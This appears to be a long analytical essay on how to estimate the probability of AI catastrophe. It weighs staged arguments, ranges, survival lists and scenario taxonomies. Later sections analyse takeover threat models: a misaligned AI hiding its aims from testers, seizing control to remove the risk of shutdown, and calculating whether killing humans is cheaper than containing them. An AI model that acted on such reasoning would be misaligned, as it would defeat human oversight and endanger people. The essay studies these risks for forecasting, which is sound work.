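Carlsmith's 65% for damage is the chance that AI will do a trillion dollars' worth of harm if people can build APS systems, have strong reasons to do so, and find safe ones much harder to make than tempting dangerous ones. It is easy to mistake for the overall chance of that much harm, which on his figures is 13.5% by this route. To supply their own value, readers have to imagine living in a world where those three conditions hold, knowing everything they would have learned by then.

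In an appendix, Carlsmith shortens the argument to three steps and drops the assumption of strong incentives. He then lowers his probability for difficulty from 40% to 35%, because without those incentives fewer dangerous systems would look attractive enough to use. The new estimate is 65% × 35% × 20%, or about 4.6%, where the last figure covers everything from the first use of dangerous systems to the catastrophe. This is close to the 5.1% from the six-step version, but Carlsmith doubts that the match proves much, since he was already used to thinking in six steps and had made the numbers agree.

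It is hard to think through everything an assumption implies. Suppose a forecaster believes that safe systems will be easy to build, and then has to assume the opposite. She should also ask why she was wrong. Perhaps researchers understand their systems less well than she thought, in which case they are also less likely to notice a dangerous one before release or to repair the situation afterwards. If she changes only the one belief, her probabilities for the later steps will still be based on the world she originally expected.

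### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks people make this mistake so reliably that they should give up the method. His main example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to pass, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets, where people bet on such events, gave him 75%. The wiki entry *multiple stage fallacy* concedes that 2% may have been a reasonable estimate in 2015, when Trump's success surprised many people. Silver more likely went wrong by assuming that Trump would still have only a 50% chance at the next stage after passing four.

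Multiplying the probabilities of individual steps can greatly underestimate the chance of an outcome if the steps tend to happen together. Suppose an outcome requires six steps, and each has a 50% chance when considered alone. Multiplying gives 1.6%. But suppose the 50% is an average over two equally likely worlds, one where each step has a 90% chance and one where each has a 10% chance. All six steps happen with probability 0.9⁶, or 53%, in the first world and almost never in the second, so the true probability is about 27%.

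Multiplication still works here if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. The first step has a 50% chance. If it happens, the dangerous world becomes nine times as likely as the safe one, so the next step has an 82% chance. After that the probabilities are 89%, 90%, 90% and 90%, and the six numbers multiply to 27%. The person who got 1.6% was right to multiply but used the wrong probabilities for the last five steps.

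One step can also make another less likely. If a trillion-dollar disaster frightened governments into shutting down dangerous systems, the damage would lower the chance of disempowerment. If two steps each have a 50% chance overall, but the second has only a 20% chance once the first has happened, the probability of both is 10%. Multiplying the overall chances would give 25%. Ignoring the links between steps can therefore make a catastrophe look too likely, although it makes one look too unlikely whenever a common cause drives all the steps in the same direction.

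Yudkowsky also objects that people tend to avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%, so a long enough list of steps will make anything look improbable. Someone who should give each of six steps 90% but gives only 80% will get 26% instead of 53%. If she splits every step in two and still gives each one 80%, she will get 7%. A sceptic who wants a low answer therefore has a reason to keep adding steps. Yudkowsky's other complaint is that a list may include steps that the outcome doesn't require. Silver's last stage was a fight at the party convention, which never took place because Trump had already won enough delegates.

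Yudkowsky called staged estimates a "doomed methodology". Kaufman (2016), whose estimate Yudkowsky had criticized, replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. He had estimated the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that later technology could revive people frozen after death. He had made each probability conditional on everything earlier going well, and he knew of no serious alternative route to revival. He also wanted cryonics to work, and had decided in advance how high the probability must be for him to sign up. He admitted that his first version had so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure. But he pointed out that businesses routinely use staged estimates to predict how many people who see an offer will buy, and that these do much better than guessing the final share directly.

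A business, however, can compare its stages with what earlier customers did. Nobody has such a record for the steps to an AI catastrophe, and often there aren't even opinions to go by. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) divides the risk into its own four components and reports no known expert estimates for any of them.

Carlsmith anticipated most of Yudkowsky's complaints and thought guessing the final probability directly had a matching fault, since it hides how many things have to happen. People may well overestimate the probability of a long chain of events when they don't multiply the probabilities of its steps. *the multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) describes failing to multiply the probabilities of independent events as a basic error that people allegedly make, and suggests Yudkowsky's analysis may help explain it. In ordinary life, success in the early stages is usually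 a reason to expect success in the later ones.

There is a little evidence on how much the steps distort people's answers about AI. Bates asked 42 people who follow the subject to estimate the probability of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, assuming somebody invents AGI, and also the probability of each of Carlsmith's later steps. Their direct estimates averaged 23.2%, while their average answers for the steps multiplied to 18.7%. For the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. The steps therefore lowered the result by a fifth to a quarter, a much smaller drop than Yudkowsky feared. However, the same people gave both answers and may have adjusted one to fit the other.

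### Ranges instead of single numbers

All the inputs are guesses, so a range seems more honest than a single number for each. Bates treated the disagreement among his respondents as a measure of uncertainty. A program picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. The geometric mean of all the results was 1.6%. Bates offered this as the best estimate of the risk, and concluded that the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

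He explains the low figure with a short calculation. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%. One low value is enough to make the product low, because the other values can't exceed 100%, and multiplying by 100% leaves the product unchanged.

The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't follow that the risk is 1.6%. For example, a chain could have two steps, each with a probability that is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, independently of the other.

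| Probability of the first step | Probability of the second step | Probability of both |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 90% | 9% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% |

The median and geometric mean of the last column are both 9%, but the arithmetic mean is 25%. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 ships, 250 for each row of the table, and can't tell which row a ship belongs to. About 250 of them will sink, most of them from the last row. Given what she knows, each ship has a 25% chance of sinking, so if she set her premiums for a 9% risk, she would collect enough to cover only 90 ships and go bankrupt.

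A person deciding about AI is in the same position as she is with a single ship. If he doesn't know which row he is in, his credence in catastrophe is the average of the four probabilities, weighted by how likely he finds each row. He needs that average to compare the cost of a safety measure with the harm it might prevent. The risk is as likely to be above the 9% median as below it, but the median doesn't account for how far above it the risk might be. With six such steps, the mean is 1.6% and the median is 0.07%, so the mean is more than twenty times the median.

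Bates borrowed his method from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord on why astronomers have found no sign of aliens. It suits that problem because the question there is how likely it is that there are no alien civilisations, not how many there are on average. Bates quotes an illustration by the writer Scott Alexander, in which God tosses a coin and creates ten billion alien civilisations if it lands heads and none if it lands tails. The average is five billion, but there is a 50% chance that there are none. For AI risk, the average is the relevant figure. If the coin instead decided whether AI would certainly kill everyone or certainly kill no one, the probability that AI kills everyone would be 50%, which is the average of 100% and 0%.

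*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* makes this argument against Bates and tests it on Carlsmith's numbers, using a modelling program called Analytica. The model replaces each of the six inputs with a range centred on Carlsmith's value and then widens the ranges. As they widen, the median risk falls from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly changes. If someone rewrites the argument so that survival requires several things all to go right, wider ranges raise the median risk instead. The median is therefore a poor guide to how much danger there is, because whether uncertainty raises or lowers it depends on how the argument is worded.

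The mean isn't immune to everything. For two uncertain probabilities *x* and *y*,

mean of *x* × *y* = (mean of *x*) × (mean of *y*) + covariance of *x* and *y*.

The covariance measures how far the two tend to be high or low together. It is zero when they are independent, as in the table, where the mean of the products is 50% × 50%, or 25%. If the two were instead equally likely to be both 10% or both 90%, the products would be 1% and 81%, with a mean of 41%. The covariance is the difference of 16 percentage points.

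Both Bates and the Analytica model draw each input separately, so they set the covariance to zero. This is probably far from the truth, because someone who thinks safe AI is hard to build is also likely to think that a dangerous one would be hard to stop. The program mixes one respondent's answers with another's, so some of its simulated respondents are very worried about one step and unworried about the next, and may not resemble anyone in the survey. The effect is visible in the Analytica model. Open Philanthropy had asked other researchers to review Carlsmith's report and give their own values, and their median risk was 9.15%. But when the model fitted a range to the reviewers' answers on each step and drew from the six ranges independently, half of the results were below 1%.

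Bates calls his method "incredibly brittle" when the inputs depend on one another. His use of the spread to decide what to study is better supported. If the risk may be either 1% or 81%, it is very useful to find out which, even though the answer won't change today's average. In his survey, self-described experts and the others disagreed most over whether a dangerous AI would gain enough power to disempower humanity. The experts gave that step 75.9% on average and the whole group 57%, which accounts for more than half of the difference between the products of their step probabilities. Research on that question could therefore narrow the range more than research on incentives, about which nearly everyone agreed.

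### Counting the ways to survive

Carlsmith's list consists of things that go wrong. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, list ways in which things could go right. They begin with an argument that has only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and the philosophers describe four ways this could happen:

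- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- People can reliably detect and disable any system that wants to.

Catastrophe requires all four routes to fail. If each has a 50% chance of working, assuming the ones before it have failed, the probability of catastrophe is 0.5⁴, or 6%. If each has a 10% chance, it is 0.9⁴, or 66%. The routes may also fail together. Suppose governments and companies are equally likely to be competent or incompetent, and each route has a 90% chance of working if they are competent and a 10% chance if they are not. Each route still has a 50% chance of working on average, but the probability of catastrophe rises from 6% to 33%.

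This is logically the same kind of argument as Carlsmith's, because every way to survive is the failure of some step towards catastrophe. In his appendix, Carlsmith restates the six steps as reasons why humanity will be fine and estimates a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. A person with consistent beliefs would get the same answer from either list.

People often give inconsistent estimates for the same step, because an event described in detail tends to sound unlikely whether it is good or bad. Asked how likely a dangerous AI is to slip past every attempt to detect it, someone might say 10%. Asked how likely detection is to save humanity, she might again say 10%, because plans often fail. Her first answer implies that detection has a 90% chance of working, and her second that it has a 10% chance. If she does this on all four points, she will put the probability of catastrophe at 0.01%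 when given a list of dangers and at 66% when given a list of rescues, while thinking she was cautious both times.

The wording of a question also affects the estimate when a forecaster can't think of a convincing answer. The commentary *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) notes that debates about AI usually take humanity's survival for granted and ask what might end it, whereas Cappelen and colleagues assume destruction and ask what might prevent it. A forecaster who can't describe a convincing danger will give it a low probability in the usual debate, but if she starts by assuming destruction, she will give a low probability to any rescue she can't describe convincingly. She can correct for this by asking about every item both ways and checking that the probabilities add up to 100%.

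The estimate changes more when survival, rather than catastrophe, requires everything on the list. The wiki entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith with Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks any one of several conditions can cause catastrophe. Suppose there are six such conditions, and each has a 50% chance of being avoided if the ones before it have been avoided. The chance of survival is then 1.6%, the same as the chance of catastrophe from six 50% steps in Carlsmith's model.

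These lists can also mislead people in the opposite direction. *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that slightly overestimating the probability of each of many routes to an outcome makes the total far too high. If ten independent dangers each have a 1% chance of killing everyone, the total risk is 9.6%. Someone who assigns 5% to each will get 40%. *generalization and the multiple stage fallacy* applies the point to arguments that an AI must fail because its training would have to prepare it for so many new circumstances at once. That reasoning would also imply that nobody could build a program that makes pictures people enjoy, because it would have to get hands, birds and composition right. Programs learned these things together, so treating each as a separate chance of failure greatly overstated the difficulty.

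Which kind of list is right depends on the facts. Soares's list fits if many companies can build dangerous AI and a single mistake by any of them would be fatal, since all of them would have to succeed or somebody would have to stop them. Carlsmith's fits better if a dangerous system has to get past a series of obstacles and people can recover from mistakes in unplanned ways. *A Model-based Approach* recommends treating this choice as uncertain too and comparing models of both kinds. A forecaster who gives equal weight to a model that yields 5% and one that yields 80% should report their mean, 42.5%.

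The lists may also cover different periods. Carlsmith stops at 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues say in their reply to critics that they are considering alignment failures over thousands of years. Their illustrative 6% and his 5% would therefore be very different forecasts, even though the numbers are close.

### Steps that share a cause

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, object to using one multiplication for every danger. They distinguish catastrophes that begin with a misaligned AI from those that begin with harmful use, a failing organisation or companies racing to release products. Multiplying an AI's capability, autonomy and access to the outside world would give the wrong answer for some of these, because a person can do great harm with a system that has hardly any autonomy. Each route needs its own list of steps, and they want a separate argument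 for every step, since evidence that AI could cause a disaster doesn't show that recovery would be impossible. They don't assign any probabilities.

Even within one route, a forecaster can multiply the steps' separate probabilities only if the steps are independent. It is often more realistic to assume only that they are conditionally independent. Two events are conditionally independent, given some fact, if a person who knows that fact learns nothing about one event from hearing that the other has happened. In the example with two equally likely worlds, the six steps were conditionally independent given the world, so it was correct to raise 90% to the sixth power within the dangerous world but wrong to do the same with the overall 50%.

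Sienicki and Sienicki warn of the same danger in their own framework, which treats preventing a catastrophe and recovering from one as separate stages. This separation "does not imply independent causes", they write, because the same institutions and infrastructure may support both. Suppose prevention and recovery each fail 10% of the time. If the two were independent, both would fail in 1% of cases. But suppose half of each 10% comes from a collapse of the communication networks that both rely on. That collapse alone makes both fail in 5% of cases, and coincidences among the remaining failures raise the total to about 5.3%. The forecaster therefore has to treat the collapse as a separate step and estimate prevention and recovery twice, once with working networks and once without them.

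## Judging whether an AI could defeat humanity when its means cannot be named

Bates's respondents disagreed most about whether a dangerous AI would gain enough power to disempower humanity. That depends partly on whether a misaligned superintelligence would succeed if it tried to overpower humanity. Whether it would have any reason to try is a separate question and needs its own probability.

Nobody can say how an AI would defeat humanity. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, expects machines to become superintelligent eventually, but complains that he has never seen a serious account of how a hostile superintelligence would wipe out humanity. He adds that people who predict a war between humans and machines seem to know nothing about how wars work. Some of them reply that they don't need to name a method.

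### The chess argument

A club player who sits down against the best chess program can't predict its moves, since if she could, she would play as well as it does. But she can predict that she will lose. The Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players, even tells her how confident to be. If her opponent is rated *D* points above her, its expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

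1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

An Elo rating gap of 100 points gives the stronger player an expected score of 64%, a gap of 400 gives 91%, and a gap of 2,000 gives 99.999%. A player rated 2,000 points below her opponent should expect to lose almost every game, even if she can't say how. If she tried to list the ways she might lose, she might think of a dozen traps and give each a 1% chance, which would add up to only 12%.

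The argument treats humanity as the club player. People who use it are often reluctant to describe a particular attack, because their listeners then argue about that attack. If someone says that a professional thief could get into a house and, when pressed, mentions the back window, the owner can put bars on that window. The thief could still try another way in.

In CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?*, Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at UNSW in Sydney, calls this way of arguing an annoying catch-22 and compares it to asking the family dog to imagine thermonuclear war. His complaint is fair if the argument rests only on our ignorance. A dog can imagine neither nuclear weapons, which humans can build, nor perpetual motion machines, which nobody can build, so its failure to imagine something isn't evidence that the thing is possible. The club player has evidence, because thousands of games have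 shown that the higher-rated player usually wins. Humanity has no such record against superintelligences, so the argument depends on how closely the conflict would resemble chess.

### When the cleverer side wins

The value of greater intelligence depends on the game. A superintelligence could not beat a careful ten-year-old at noughts and crosses, because anyone who avoids mistakes can force a draw. In chess, greater skill can make up for only so much missing material. A competent amateur with a full set of pieces should beat even the best chess program if the program starts with only its king and pawns. A newly built superintelligence might be in a similar position, with brilliant plans but no army, mines or factories of its own.

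In *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, the physicist and science fiction writer Kaveh (2026) rejects the chess comparison on similar grounds. He has always assumed that machines better than the best humans are possible. He objects that extinction scenarios devote tens of thousands of words to computer science, then describe humanity's defeat in two or three vague paragraphs. He thinks they treat the physical world as a computer to hack. But a machine civilisation, he argues, needs enormous quantities of material that take a long time to move around the globe, and somebody would probably notice the preparations for a simultaneous worldwide attack.

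The size of the gap between AI and human ability also matters, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues in *The Problem* (2024) that AI won't stay near the human level for long. Within a year, programs for the board game Go went from never having won a match against a professional to never losing one to the best players. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed all human players after three days of training, without studying any human games. MIRI also points out that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that engineers can enlarge a computer far more easily than evolution can enlarge a skull.

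These are good reasons to expect a large gap in thinking, but weaker evidence of a large gap in power. AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, which was possible because a short program can reproduce the rules of Go exactly. No program reproduces a battlefield or a living cell as accurately, so an AI would need experiments to master them, and those take time. Suppose a weapons project takes ten years, eight of them spent thinking and two waiting for experiments and construction. An AI that thinks ten million times faster finishes the thinking in under a minute, but the project still takes two years. The AI could shorten those two years only by needing fewer experiments or by running more of them at once, which would require more laboratories.

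Scott Alexander's measure of superintelligence in *My AI Opinions* can be used without naming the means an AI would use to defeat humanity. He asks when an AI could advance technology by a century in one year "if given independent control of resources like labs and factories". An opponent with weapons from a century ahead would probably beat any present army, but the AI would first have to gain control of the labs and factories.

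A person who is unsure whether the chess comparison holds can't take her confidence from the chessboard. Suppose she gives a 60% chance that the conflict would be enough like chess for the AI to win 99% of the time, and a 40% chance that physical obstacles would cut its chances to 10%. Her probability that it wins is

0.6 × 99% + 0.4 × 10% = 63%.

To reach 95%, she would have to be about 96% sure that the comparison holds. Making the AI cleverer doesn't help, since that could only raise the 99% to 100%. To get below 1%, a sceptic has to be just as sure that the comparison fails, and also that physical obstacles would almost always stop the AI.

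### Obstacles that depend on people

Walsh makes a related objection to the paperclip scenario, a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which a superintelligence designed to make paperclips turns all available matter into them. Walsh says that intelligence should not be confused with power. He argues that turning the planet into paperclip factories would require planning permission, that interest groups would go to court, and that activists would block the bulldozers. He compares this opposition with the growing public resistance to data centres.

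His examples show that clever people don't automatically get their way, but every obstacle he names depends on humans still controlling their institutions. These obstacles would slow an AI that openly asked to cover the Earth in factories, though they would be much less use against one whose projects people wanted, or one that already influenced the officials who grant permits. Companies are still building data centres despite the resistance, because the people who want them have money and political support.

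The AI's need for human labour is a more solid obstacle. Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* lists what an AI needs to keep running, including electricity, cooling, specialised chips, technicians and long supply chains. If people cut off the power or the network, the AI would usually stop. It would also soon stop if it killed the people who maintain these systems, so a superintelligence that wanted to survive would have a strong reason to spare them. An AI that didn't care about surviving would lack that reason, but it would still have to finish its attack before the power failed.

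### Waiting for the factories

The usual reply to all these obstacles is that the AI could wait until people have removed them. AI 2027, a detailed scenario by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, describes how this might happen. In one of its two endings, American companies and the government race to deploy a superintelligent AI that is secretly misaligned. The AI wants a larger role in the economy, which they already want to give it. It discredits people who resist and gains so much influence over the government that a shutdown becomes very unlikely. The country then builds robots quickly. Once there are enough of them to replace human workers, the AI kills everyone with a biological weapon and continues building.

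This answers much of the argument from friction. The AI needs no secret supply chain, because humans dig the mines and build the factories for their own profit. An inspector would find nothing suspicious about a robot factory in a country full of them. According to a separate paper by RAND, an American research organisation that works on national security, millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI.

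If the AI waited, it would have to hide its aims for years from the people testing it, who could use the time to improve their tests or replace it. It might also have rivals. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a scenario with two strong competitors only a month behind the leading company. Their AIs might expose a plot or join it, and the chess comparison doesn't help predict which, because chess has only two players.

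AI 2027 puts human extinction in 2030, and Kaveh's point about hauling material still counts against that date. If robot factories build more robot factories and their output doubles every three months, it grows about a thousandfold in two and a half years, but if it doubles every two years, the same growth takes twenty years. Someone who thinks 2030 is absurd may agree with everything in the scenario except the doubling time, and would then have reason to expect the danger later rather than dismiss it.

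*15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* found that robotics lagged behind other areas of AI. At the time, nearly all visible progress in AI was in work done inside a computer, and the public had no robot equivalent of ChatGPT to try. The human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors. Some companies had fitted thousands into a robotic fingertip, but none had made such small sensors durable enough for heavy use. Demonstration videos are poor evidence of progress, because the makers may show the one success in a hundred attempts.

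### Taking control, killing most people and killing everyone

"Defeating humanity" has so far covered several outcomes that require different abilities. To disempower humanity, an AI needs enough control over governments, weapons and production that people can never take them back. It may not have to kill many people, and it may not even need robots, since dictators rule countries while depending entirely on their subjects' labour. Killing most people requires destruction on an enormous scale, and the survivors might rebuild if the AI's own machinery also collapsed. Killing everyone also requires finding the people who are hardest to reach.

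In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer describes how he and two colleagues at RAND studied whether an AI could cause human extinction, leaving aside whether it would try. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They tested this hypothesis on three familiar dangers.

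| Danger | Could it kill everyone? | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war with every existing warhead | Probably not | There are too few weapons to reach a scattered population or contaminate all farmland |
| Engineered pandemics | Plausibly | Communities would isolate themselves |
| Warming from carbon dioxide | No | People would move to places that were still habitable, even the poles |
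| Warming from much stronger gases | Yes, with enough of them | The AI would have to organise production on an industrial scale and evade international monitoring |

Walsh worries less about pandemics, because viruses that spread easily are typically less deadly. Vermeer's team thought that deliberate design could probably overcome this tendency of natural diseases, but they saw the difficulty of reaching everybody as a bigger obstacle. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000, it would have to kill about 99.99994%, and the last survivors would be the most isolated or best prepared. Forecasters seem to take this into account. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) cites a group who gave a 2.1% chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity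 by the end of the century, but only a 0.38% chance that it causes extinction.

The RAND team concluded that an AI would fail to exterminate humanity unless it met four requirements:

- It has human extinction as an objective.
- It controls the physical systems that create the danger.
- It can persuade people to help and hide what it is doing for long enough.
- It can keep operating without people, because after society collapsed it would still have to deal with the survivors.

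The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reported the result as showing that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own. But the four requirements also apply to future systems, and Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI that meets them all, perhaps by accident.

The requirement that the AI must aim at extinction is the most doubtful. AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* accepts that remote communities might survive an attack and that an AI might not bother to hunt them down, but argues that they would die later from the side effects of the AI's industry. If factories, power plants and data centres kept multiplying, they could cover the land or heat the planet beyond what people can survive, whether or not the AI intended to harm anyone. Vermeer writes that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident,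 but those scenarios were all attacks and did not include unlimited industrial growth. The side-effects argument assumes that an AI already has uncontested control and cares nothing for humans, so it gives no reason to expect extinction from an AI that still needs human workers.

### Why a list of scenarios gives only a lower bound

The RAND study cannot settle the chess argument, because it examined three dangers that people already knew about. A superintelligence might use something else. A longer list would help, but Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, show why no list of stories could be complete. They define omnicide as the killing of all or almost all humans, and sort every possible case that involves AI by whose intention to kill lies behind it:

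- Nobody's. An economy of robots gradually replaces farmland with infrastructure for machines, and people starve.
- A state's. Automated armies answer one another's border violations until a global war kills almost everyone.
- An institution's. Robotics companies fight governments, and one of them releases a disease.
- A few individuals'. Terrorists rehearse their plan in simulated worlds before carrying it out.
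- An AI's own. AI systems seize power, win a war with the help of human allies, and later dispose of the survivors.

The five categories cover every case, since someone or something either intended to kill or did not. Putting each case into the first category that fits also makes them mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add up to the total probability of omnicide. The stories are only examples. In the last one, an AI that runs a social network sends a robot with a bag of cash to bribe an employee of another AI company. The chance that events will follow this plot is practically zero, but that is very weak evidence about the chance that an AI will seize power in some other way.

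If *L* is the event that at least one scenario on a list comes true, and *C* is the catastrophe to which all of them lead, then

P(*C*) = P(*L*) + P(*C* and not *L*).

The last term cannot be negative, so P(*L*) is a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe. Refuting every scenario on the list lowers this bound to zero but does not change the last term, so it does not show that catastrophe is unlikely.

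Adding up the scenarios' probabilities can also overstate the total. If two stories each have a 3% chance, and there is a 2% chance that both come true, the chance of at least one is 4%, not 6%. The bound is also reliable only if the estimates in it are, and we can't use the formula to work out how large the last term is. The chess argument amounts to a claim that this term is large, while Kaveh's reply amounts to a claim that physical limits would block the unlisted routes too. Kaveh's claim is easier to support for limits that every route shares, such as the need for electricity, than for obstacles to one particular weapon.

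Critch and Tsimerman give no probabilities, and their five categories don't match every question about AI. The categories leave out extinction through falling birth rates and futures in which people survive but have no power. They also include killings that humans intend, most of which a forecaster interested only in misaligned AI would exclude.

### Estimating two periods separately

Much of the disagreement about ability is really about when AI will stop depending on human labour. A forecaster can make this visible by dividing the future at that point. The near term lasts as long as mines, power stations and chip factories would soon fail without people. The later period begins when machines can run and repair them all. For each outcome, she then estimates three probabilities, assuming throughout that a misaligned superintelligence exists and tries to bring that outcome about:

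- *N*, the probability that it could succeed in the near term;
- *q*, the probability that the later period begins before her deadline, if the AI could not succeed earlier;
- *M*, the probability that it could then succeed before the deadline.

The probability that it could succeed by the deadline is

*N* + (1 − *N*) × *q* × *M*.

The table shows invented values for a distant deadline, with *q* at 50%, and an early one, with *q* at 5%. For simplicity, *N* and *M* are the same for both, although an early deadline would probably lower them too.

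| Outcome | *N* | *M* | Distant deadline | Early deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disempowering humanity | 15% | 80% | 49% | 18% |
| Killing most people | 5% | 75% | 41% | 9% |
| Killing everyone | 0.5% | 60% | 30% | 3.5% |

These probabilities assume that the AI tries, so they would have to be multiplied by the chance that it does to give the overall risk. The early deadline cuts the probability of killing everyone by a factor of nearly nine, but the probability of disempowerment by a factor of less than three. Slow supply chains and clumsy robots are therefore strong objections to a forecast of extinction by 2030, but much weaker objections to a forecast that people will have lost control by then.

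The formula also shows what a confident forecaster has to believe. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that a misaligned AI kills everyone by 2030, and agrees that it could hardly do so while it needed human workers. They must then think there is at least about a 50% chance that machines will be able to run the world's essential industry by 2030. Someone who thinks that no AI will ever be able to kill everyone must either expect that machines will never be able to run that industry, or explain what would stop an AI that controlled machines that could.

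## Judging whether it would be cheaper to contain humans than to kill them

An AI that could defeat humanity would still need a reason to do so. One possible reason is self-defence, since people might stop it from reaching its goals. Suppose a misaligned superintelligence would win a fight, and humans matter to it only as a threat. A real one might also want their land or sunlight, leave the Earth or bargain with them, but a forecaster has to judge those possibilities separately. If only the threat counts, the AI can either kill people or contain them, which here means leaving them alive but unable to endanger it.

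### What humans could do to it

| What people could do | To an AI slightly ahead of them | To an AI far ahead of them |
|---|---|---|
| Switch it off or retrain it | Easy while they control its computers | Very hard once it runs on machines they can't reach |
| Attack its power stations, data centres or factories | Could cripple it | A loss it could quickly repair |
| Build a rival AI | The rival might catch up | Disputed |

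Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates how much an AI would give up to be rid of the off switch. In his model, the AI earns one unit of whatever it values at each step, and at each step people may shut it down for good with probability *p*. It values a unit one step later only *g* times as much, so a *g* close to 1 describes a patient AI. If it takes control, which always works in the model, it loses that step's earnings and pays a one-off cost. Taking control is worthwhile if the one-off cost is below

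*g*/(1 − *g*) − 1/(1 − *g*(1 − *p*)).

The first term is the value of its future earnings once nobody can shut it down. The second is the value of carrying on under human control. For an AI with a *g* of 0.99, the formula gives these limits:

| Chance of shutdown at each step | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|
| 10% | 89.8 units |
| 1% | 48.7 units |
| 0.1% | 8.0 units |
| 0.01% | nothing |

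Saklakov concludes that a capable, far-sighted AI will seize control by default unless its makers align it well or institutions restrain it. But in the table, the motive disappears as the danger shrinks. At a risk of 0.01%, the AI wouldn't take control even if its only loss were one step's reward. A more patient AI, with a *g* of 0.999, would give up about 90 units to remove the same risk, so a threat that looks negligible to us may still matter to a machine that plans for the very distant future.

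In this model, taking control could mean just disabling a switch. The formula therefore sets an upper limit on what the AI would give up to remove the danger, whatever method it used. It doesn't show whether killing people would be the method that required it to give up the least.

Attacks on the AI's equipment also matter less as the AI grows. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, measures the harm people could do as a fraction of what the AI can produce. If saboteurs can destroy £10 billion of output, that is a tenth of the output of an AI that produces £100 billion, but only 0.01% of the output of one that produces £100 trillion. The fraction falls towards zero unless people's power to do damage grows as fast as the AI's abilities. The threat from bombs and sabotage probably wouldn't grow that fast, but the threat from a rival AI might, because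 the rival could improve too.

### The argument for cheap containment

The case against killing in self-defence has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The greater the AI's advantage over humans, the less harm they can do to it.
2. The greater its advantage, the less it has to spend to remove the remaining danger without killing them.
3. Therefore, an AI with a vast advantage would gain little by killing humans.

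An AI could remove the danger humans pose to it without killing them. It could take away the few capabilities that matter, such as missiles and the factories that make advanced chips. It could run power grids and hospitals so well that nobody would dare to switch it off. It could also persuade people that it was harmless, or that resisting it was pointless. None of these methods has to work on everyone, because a farmer who hates the AI but has no computers is no danger to it.

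The economist Joshua Gans made a version of this argument in 2023 in *Why I am not worried about Superintelligent machines killing us all*, after watching a public debate on whether AI threatens humanity's existence. He grants that a superintelligence will emerge but asks why it would bother to kill us. He argues that killing everyone might not be easy, and that humans would be more of a threat to a machine that had gone to war with them than to one that had left them in peace. He adds that mosquitoes still exist because people know the downsides of wiping out lesser species.

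He also argues that a superintelligence may not yet know which of the Earth's resources it will need. If it is rational and patient, it should keep its options open and not wreck the planet. An AI that contains humans can still kill them later, but it can't reverse their extinction. For example, suppose containing humans takes an AI 5 more units of resources than killing them, and it sees a 1% chance that living humans will one day be worth 1,000 units to it. Keeping them alive is then worth 10 units on average, which is more than the extra 5 units, so the AI should contain them.

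This is a good reason to delay, but it weakens as the AI learns what humans are worth to it. An AI might also keep much of the option without keeping people alive, by storing their genetic material and detailed records of their brains. Gans's remark about war holds if people survive the attack for a year, since they would all become enemies, but not if it kills them before they notice. Gans also can't fully rely on both killing being hard and containment being easy, because an AI that finds it hard to kill people probably doesn't yet have the vast advantage that would make containing them easy.

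### Cheap does not mean cheaper

The two premises support a conclusion about how much the AI would gain, but not about what it would do. If the AI cares about nothing except cost, it compares two totals. Let *K* be the cost of killing everyone, *N* the cost of containing them, and *R* the average loss it expects from whatever danger remains after containment. Assuming that killing removes the danger completely, the AI will kill if

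*K* < *N* + *R*.

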